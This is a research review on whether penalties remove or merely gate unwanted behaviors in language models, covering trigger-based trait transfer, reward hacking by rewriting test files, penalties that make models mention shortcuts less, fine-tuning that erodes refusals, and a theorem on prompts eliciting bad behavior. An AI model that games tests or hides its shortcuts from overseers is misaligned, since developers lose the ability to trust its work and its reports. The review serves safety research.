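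A more artificial experiment produced a larger effect. Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction to the training data, the trained copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. No list contained a German word, so this is a case of subliminal learning. Training for longer on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect.

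The same thing happened in a small image classifier, which involved no subliminal learning. The researchers marked the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and labeled them all 7. They trained the network on 500 of these and on correctly labeled larger digits. It then classified 9.8% of the other digits as 7 when they carried the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4, without the patch, raised this rate to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled larger digits instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%, so the increase came from the contrast between small digits with and without the patch rather than from the amount of data.

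Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model that has two features. In the German experiment, the task feature represents a request to continue a list of numbers, and the trigger feature represents the name Michael. Each has a coefficient, and the strength of the trait is the sum of the coefficients for the features that are present. The bad examples contain both features and the full trait, so training pushes toward

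task coefficient + trigger coefficient = 1

Many pairs of coefficients satisfy this equation. Regularization, a penalty on large coefficients that keeps the model near its starting point, determines which pair the model learns. It has the same effect as adding examples without the trait, *a* of them with only the task feature and *c* with only the trigger feature. Clarke and colleagues assume that *c* is much larger than *a*, because a single name is a weak signal compared with the whole form of a request. Attributing the trait to the task then incurs a smaller penalty than attributing it to the trigger.

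Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they make that attribution more expensive. With n_p bad examples and n_c clean ones that match them closely, the best fit satisfies

n_p × (unexplained part of the trait) = (a + n_c) × task coefficient = c × trigger coefficient

The unexplained part and the two coefficients add up to 1, which gives

trigger coefficient = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

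A chat message from Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so the trigger coefficient is also the strength of the trait in chat. The researchers illustrate the model with a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 bad examples:

| Clean examples | Task coefficient | Trigger coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Without clean examples, the model assigns nearly all of the trait to the number task, so the trait does not appear in chat. As clean examples rule out the task, the name becomes the better explanation. Clean data unrelated to the task leaves the trigger coefficient at 0.03, which fits the finding that the closest contrast had the strongest effect. Similarly, in the Rescorla-Wagner model of conditioning, a tone gains strength when a shock follows a light and tone together but not the light alone.

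The regression is a simplified hypothesis. It does not explain why training on 50,000 or more bad lists, without any clean data, led another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, to answer in German, or why the choice of optimizer mattered. It describes which inputs evoke a trait but does not identify which parts of the network produce it.

Clarke and colleagues did not study penalties, but the same arithmetic suggests how a penalty could create a gate. Suppose training suppresses a behavior on 5,000 chat prompts. These prompts have one feature that is specific to chat and one that they share with agentic tasks, and regularization counts as 1,500 examples against each. The regression can then estimate how much suppression reaches each setting:

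| Training | Suppression in chat | Suppression in agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on 5,000 chat prompts | 87% | 43% |
| Same, plus 5,000 agentic tasks that preserve the behavior | 80% | 15% |
| Penalty on 5,000 chat prompts and 5,000 agentic tasks | 95% | 80% |

When training penalizes the behavior only in chat, the suppression divides evenly between the two features, and half of it carries over to agentic tasks. If other training preserves the behavior in agentic tasks, most of the suppression becomes tied to chat. If training penalizes the behavior in both settings, the suppression becomes tied to what the settings share. The numbers are invented, but the pattern would explain why varied safety training worked better for MacDiarmid and colleagues than chat training alone. This does not show that varied training removes more of the underlying computation, because a gate that closes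 in both settings would produce the same result.

### Penalties in new situations

An early experiment on actual negative updates asked whether a model could learn text from seeing it only as a bad example. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, in three phases:

1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular". Each password had 16 tokens, chosen from a set of 26.
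2. DPO trained it to prefer random passwords over 2,560 particular ones, which appeared 60 times each as rejected text. Half the network stayed frozen.
3. The model learned to write 95% of the rejected passwords after the word "reverse", while DPO continued to penalize all of them after "regular".

The test used the remaining 5% of the passwords, which the model had seen only as rejected text. After "reverse", their tokens became 13% more likely than chance on average, or about 4.3% instead of 3.8%. The increase was small and temporary but consistent across eight runs. It occurred only with the two prefixes and the frozen layers, only in some models, and only when the held-out passwords made up less than a quarter of the rejected ones.

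To make particular passwords less likely than random ones, the network had to store some information about them, and with the changed prefix, a little of that information made them more likely instead. The penalty therefore added knowledge of the passwords rather than removing it. This is mainly a risk when the rejected text comes from a fixed dataset rather than the model's own samples.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested penalties on reward hacking more directly. Their models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The models could edit both the solution file and the file that tests it, so they could cheat by rewriting the test to accept anything. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. After GRPO training that rewarded passing the test, the model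 cheated more than 96% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning with 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 deducted from the reward for cheating. Even with the largest deduction, a cheat earned more than a failed attempt. Leaving aside a reward for correct formatting, an honest solution earned 1, a cheat 0.25 and a failure 0. In a group of four honest solutions and four cheats, the average is 0.625, so each cheat has an advantage of −0.375 before scaling. In a group of four cheats and four failures, the average is 0.125, so each cheat has an advantage of 0.125. The deduction therefore leads to a negative update on cheating only when the model can solve the puzzle honestly often enough.

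The deductions still reduced cheating to below 20%, with larger deductions reducing it more, and the model kept getting better at solving puzzles. Prompts that forbade cheating reduced it faster but ruined performance. Under the strictest prompt, the share of puzzles solved honestly fell to zero.

Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other condition. But thezvi reports that in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, removing examples of cheating from the training set did not help, because the remaining data contained enough other evidence of cheating.

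The penalties also reduced cheating on new tasks. When training included no penalty, 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, were cheats. Larger penalties reduced this to 15%. On problems from the programming site LeetCode, the rate fell from 14% to 3%. In the puzzles, the model had cheated by rewriting the test file, whereas on HumanEval it copied expected answers from the visible tests into its code. The penalties must therefore have affected something broader than one method of cheating, although the HumanEval rate stayed well above the original model's 3%.

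Another language model judged which solutions were cheats, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial. A penalty can also make misconduct less visible. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an October 2026 safety report that describes a small Google training run in which a penalty reached the model's written reasoning. The model then mentioned shortcuts less often, but that did not show that it took fewer. Khalifa and colleagues measured cheating in the code itself, so this concern applies less to their results.

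The larger limitation is that the penalty applied throughout reinforcement learning. The model hardly cheated after fine-tuning, and the habit grew only during reinforcement learning, so the penalty mostly kept cheating from becoming common instead of suppressing an established behavior. To test suppression, the researchers would have had to let the cheating rate reach 96% before introducing the penalty, and then measure cheating on HumanEval.

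## Whether inhibition is enough for safe AI systems

Khalifa and colleagues' penalties made cheating much rarer, but probably left the model able to cheat. Researchers disagree about how much such a leftover ability matters. Some assume that a well-trained inhibition can make a system safe enough if the developer controls how people use and modify it. Others argue that inhibition is too fragile, because further training, an unusual prompt or an unforeseen situation can weaken it.

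### The case for inhibition

Users encounter only a model's behavior, so if nobody outside the developer can retrain the model, it matters little to them that retraining would quickly bring an old behavior back. A developer that keeps the weights private can also offer fine-tuning as a service, check customers' data, add examples of safe behavior and test the result before anyone uses it.

Some research supports this approach. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that adding safety data can limit the loss of safety during fine-tuning. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) presents a training method that steers updates away from directions that would weaken safety. The method reportedly preserves safety better than standard fine-tuning but takes more computation per step.

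A second argument is that a model has to understand harmful things to refuse them. For example, a model that knew nothing about fraud could not recognize a request to help with it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) come close to defending this position in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small language model, on different proportions of clean and toxic text. More toxic text made the models' raw output more toxic, but also gave them a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. Techniques that adjust a model's internal activity as it runs could then reduce toxic output with less harm to its general abilities. However, these techniques work only while whoever runs the model keeps applying them.

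### The case against relying on it

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) states the opposing view as a "vulnerability argument" that a model is unsafe if people can easily remove its safeguards, however well it behaves in use. This applies most clearly to open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall published weights or control what others train them to do.

The paper sets four conditions for a durable defense. The defense should resist harmful training, either strongly, so that no amount of training succeeds, or weakly, so that success takes more training than an attacker's budget allows. It should also preserve the model's other abilities, work against data the defender has not seen, and still allow harmless fine-tuning.

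By this standard, even removing a behavior provides only weak resistance if the behavior is easy to teach from scratch, and rudeness may take much less training to teach than specialist biology.

Controlling the weights also does not ensure that an inhibition will work in new situations. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, much of the model's misalignment in agentic tasks remained after safety training in chat, although nobody had tampered with it.

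### Safety loss under ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken safety even when nobody intends it to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the responses from 1 to 5. The table shows how often responses scored 5, the most harmful.

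| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 19.7% with 500 of them, compared with 31.8% without them. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, still far above the original 5.5%. Qi and colleagues point out that the model's original safety came from reinforcement learning, which a few hundred written refusals may not replace.

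Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found larger safety losses in newer models after training on only 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights frozen. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe responses to harmful requests.

| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
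|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Same, with about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Same, with about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Extra safety training brought the starting rate to zero but gave little protection when fine-tuning could change all the weights. A perfect score before fine-tuning was therefore almost useless for predicting how well the inhibition would last.

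The largest losses of safety partly reflect general damage to the models. Training all of Llama's weights on 100 examples lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 68.6% to 55.0%, and 5,000 examples lowered it to 28.0%, close to guessing. A developer would probably reject such a model even if it were safe. But Qwen lost only 4.6 points on MMLU after 100 examples while its rate of unsafe responses rose to 63.6%, so general damage cannot explain all of the lost safety. With LoRA and 100 examples, both models kept nearly all of their MMLU scores and most of their safety.

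### Whether fine-tuning removes the refusal

The inhibition itself may survive this kind of training in a suppressed form. Guo and colleagues read the fine-tuned Llama model's internal state layer by layer and found that the scores of words that begin a refusal still rose toward the output, but the scores of words that begin a compliant answer now rose earlier and further.

After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe responses back to zero. Starting the response with a fixed apology, without any retraining, lowered the rate of unsafe responses from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with only 256 extra safety examples.

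This suggests that harmless fine-tuning gated the refusal, much as safety training gates harmful answers. But ten examples might also teach refusal to a capable model with no earlier safety training, so fast recovery alone does not establish savings. In another test, copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because that state largely determines the next token's logits, so almost any difference between two models would appear to come from there.

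The quick recovery helps developers because a lapse found in testing may be easy to repair. It doesn't protect published weights, since whoever fine-tunes them would have to choose to make the repair.

### A geometric account

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that even harmless fine-tuning reaches the weight directions that a model's safety depends on, because the path of training curves. A random change to the weights would almost entirely miss them. If a model has a billion weights and its safety depends on 100 directions, only about one ten-millionth of the change's squared length would lie in those directions.

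They measure the loss of safety by how much less likely the model's ideal responses become. For a small change in the weights, this is approximately

loss of safety = ½ × sum of (sensitivity of a direction × squared movement in that direction)

The "alignment instability condition" has three parts: a few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity, fine-tuning initially moves almost at right angles to them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the path toward them.

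An example with two weights shows how this works. Let x affect only the new task, let y affect safety as well, and start both at zero. Suppose fine-tuning tries to increase

x + 0.1 × x × y

At the start, changing y alone does nothing for the task, so training moves only x. Once x has grown, a larger y also helps, and training begins to push it up. After an amount of training t, x is about t and y is about 0.05 × t². If the loss of safety is 4 × y², the values are:

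| Training t | Movement in x | Movement in y | Loss of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 2.56 |

Springer and colleagues prove that, under their condition, the loss grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time during an initial period. The movement grows with the square of training time and the loss with the square of the movement, so each doubling of training time multiplies the loss by 16. A check early in fine-tuning could therefore find almost no damage shortly before the loss became serious. Blocking the sensitive directions once at the start would also not be enough, since the path may bend toward them later and the directions themselves can shift.

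The proof applies only when the condition holds, so it does not show that every harmless dataset weakens safety. The researchers found that measuring the curvature required by the third part would take too much computation. Instead, they confirmed experimentally that the sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, and tested whether the overlap between those directions and the change in weights predicts harm. Higher overlap generally went with more harmful responses when they trained all the weights, but they did not find the same clear relationship with LoRA.

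The paper's own results also count against its claim that degradation is unavoidable. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before fine-tuning. After LoRA training on three harmless datasets, it scored 1.10, 1.10 and 1.31, so two of the three did not make it measurably more harmful. Qwen3-1.7B started at 1.24 and rose to between 2.07 and 3.63 after training on the same data.

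Guo and colleagues' results fit the idea that fine-tuning can weaken safety without conflicting with it at the start. Even when they selected harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, Llama's rate of unsafe responses rose to between 53% and 71%. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other possible explanations, including safety training that mainly affects the first few tokens, a tendency to return to habits from pretraining, and similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety data. Its own explanation emphasizes small weight changes that accumulate in dangerous directions.

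### Whether some prompt can always elicit a behavior

Even if nobody changes a model's weights, prompts can change its behavior. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that making a behavior rare can't protect against every prompt. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

model = α × badly behaved component + (1 − α) × well-behaved component

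The weight α is the bad component's share before any prompt, and safety training makes it small. A prompt is then evidence about which component is producing the text. Each sentence typical of the bad component raises that component's log-odds by at least β on average. A larger β means the two components are easier to tell apart.

The theorem states that, whenever α is above zero, some prompt of about

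(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β sentences

brings the model's average behavior to within ε of the bad component's guaranteed level of badness, on a scale from −1 to +1. If α is two in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, five sentences are enough. Making α a thousand times smaller adds only about 1.4 sentences. That is a poor return on training, given that a penalty on a model's own samples needs roughly a thousand times as many steps to make a behavior a thousand times rarer.

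Safety training might even make the bad component easier to bring out. Wolf and colleagues measured β in Llama 2 and found that it was about five times as large in the safety-trained model as in the pretrained one. If training lowered α from 1% to two in a billion but raised β from 1 to 5, the number of sentences needed to make the two components equally likely would fall from 4.6 to 4. The researchers present this effect as a conjecture. Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so they used a separately trained model in place of the bad one.

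Besides a nonzero probability of the behavior, the theorem assumes that the model splits into these two components and weighs them by Bayes' rule, that further text always provides more evidence to distinguish them, and that the bad component stays bad after every possible prompt. Roger, who ran the experiment with penalized passwords, objected that these assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. If a model is 99% likely to be friendly and 1% likely to be malicious, and a long enough prompt can always favor the malicious side, it is fairly obvious that some prompt will make it malicious. In his view, the paper formalizes the idea that language models simulate different characters but does not prove it.

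The theorem depends heavily on the last assumption. A model might say something harmful 20% of the time without a prompt but never with one, so no prompt could make the harmful behavior more likely. The theorem does not cover this model, because the model's bad component behaves well after a prompt. Training a model to recover from a harmful beginning, as Young proposes, is also meant to make the assumption false.

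We can't tell whether a penalized behavior was removed or only gated from its nonzero probability alone, because softmax gives every possible text some probability, even in a model that never learned the relevant material. The answer depends on whether the model contains something like a persistent bad component, and the theorem assumes that it does.

### Prohibitions and positive values

If inhibition is fragile, it might help to train a model toward something good instead of only away from something bad, as the AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*. He thinks of a learner's values as many separate tendencies, or "shards", that become active in particular situations.

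Turner's example is a baby who learns to drink juice when it is in front of her. Later she learns to turn toward juice nearby, and then to go and find it. Each step leads to more juice, which strengthens the tendency and extends it to new situations. A rule against killing does not build on itself this way, because obeying it does not lead the learner to more situations where the rule earns a reward. The rule may therefore stay simple while other goals become more sophisticated, and a capable planner might then find plans that cause deaths without activating it. Turner therefore recommends training AI systems to protect and help people, though he says the argument rests on his current guesses and intuitions.

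Turner accepts the reply that only differences in reward matter for optimal policies, but says this may not hold for learned ones. Suppose one scheme gives 1 for helping and 0 for harming, and another gives 0 for helping and −1 for harming. Helping is better by 1 in both, so the optimal policy is the same. But positive reward strengthens the circuits that produced an action and negative reward weakens them, so a learner could develop differently under the two schemes.

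This answer depends on the algorithm. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, the two schemes produce identical updates even for an imperfect learner. Turner's distinction matters more when an algorithm uses raw rewards.

The reply also works only if rewards shift by the same amount everywhere. If an agent earns 0 by staying out of a situation, it has a reason to enter when helping there earns 1, but not when helping earns 0 and harming earns −1. So rewarding good conduct can lead an agent to seek out chances to help, while punishing bad conduct can lead it to avoid situations where it must choose between helping and harming.

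A further comment on Turner's post suggests that the important difference is how much the outcome depends on the learner's behavior. An agent that never comes near to killing anyone gets the same result whatever it does, so it learns nothing more about the rule. A positive goal has the same problem if the agent always achieves it or can never achieve it. This matches the way the training signal from a penalty fades as the penalized behavior becomes rare. A goal that leaves room for improvement, such as giving more useful help, would keep producing a training signal after a simple prohibition had stopped.

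The discussion includes no experiment, and evidence from other studies is mixed. Punishment suppressed rats' behavior for longer when the rats had another way to get food, which supports training an alternative behavior. But the penalties Khalifa and colleagues used also reduced a form of cheating that was absent from training, so prohibitions can generalize more broadly than Turner expects.

### Knowledge and the disposition to use it

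The two sides often mean different things when they ask whether a model has lost something harmful. They may mean knowledge, which is what the model could do or explain, or a disposition, which is its tendency to act in a certain way when it has the chance. Instructions for making a pathogen are mainly knowledge, while cheating on a test or deceiving a supervisor mainly reflects a disposition.

Filtering information about biological threats out of the training data did not teach O'Brien and colleagues' models to withhold help, since they still used such information when a passage supplied it. Safety training, by contrast, may make a model reliably decline to explain something without removing the information from the model.

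Removing specialist knowledge is a sensible goal because few other tasks need that knowledge, and teaching it again takes data and effort. But a model needs to understand deception to follow a novel or notice that a user is lying, so removing that understanding would damage abilities that safety depends on.

Removing a disposition would therefore have to mean something narrower, such as deleting the step from seeing an opportunity to cheat to taking it. A model may relearn that step so easily that a relearning test could not distinguish removal from gating, and neither would then give much protection against someone determined to retrain the model. Testing behavior in new situations would be more useful.

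### When each position is right

Inhibition can be enough when the developer keeps the weights private, controls all later training and repeats its safety tests after every change. The developer's own updates need the same tests as customers' fine-tuning, because training on harmless data can weaken safety no matter who chooses the data. The training must also cover the kinds of situations the system will face, and people or other systems must be able to catch the remaining failures. Under these conditions, the system's remaining knowledge of the penalized behavior is often necessary, and the risk that retraining could quickly bring the behavior back is tolerable.

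The argument from fragility holds for models with published weights and dangerous knowledge that is hard to obtain elsewhere. Refusals can't reliably protect such knowledge, so it is better to keep it out of the training data, use a method that comes close to removing it, or not publish the weights. The argument also holds for systems that work in settings far from their training, even if the developer never releases their weights, because keeping the weights private does not make the inhibition cover more situations.

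Whether inhibition is enough also depends on how much harm a single failure can do. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. At a million similar requests a day, that allows up to about 1,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and the result would apply only to situations like those tested. The remaining risk may be acceptable for rude answers, but not for an action that could cause a disaster the first time it occurred.
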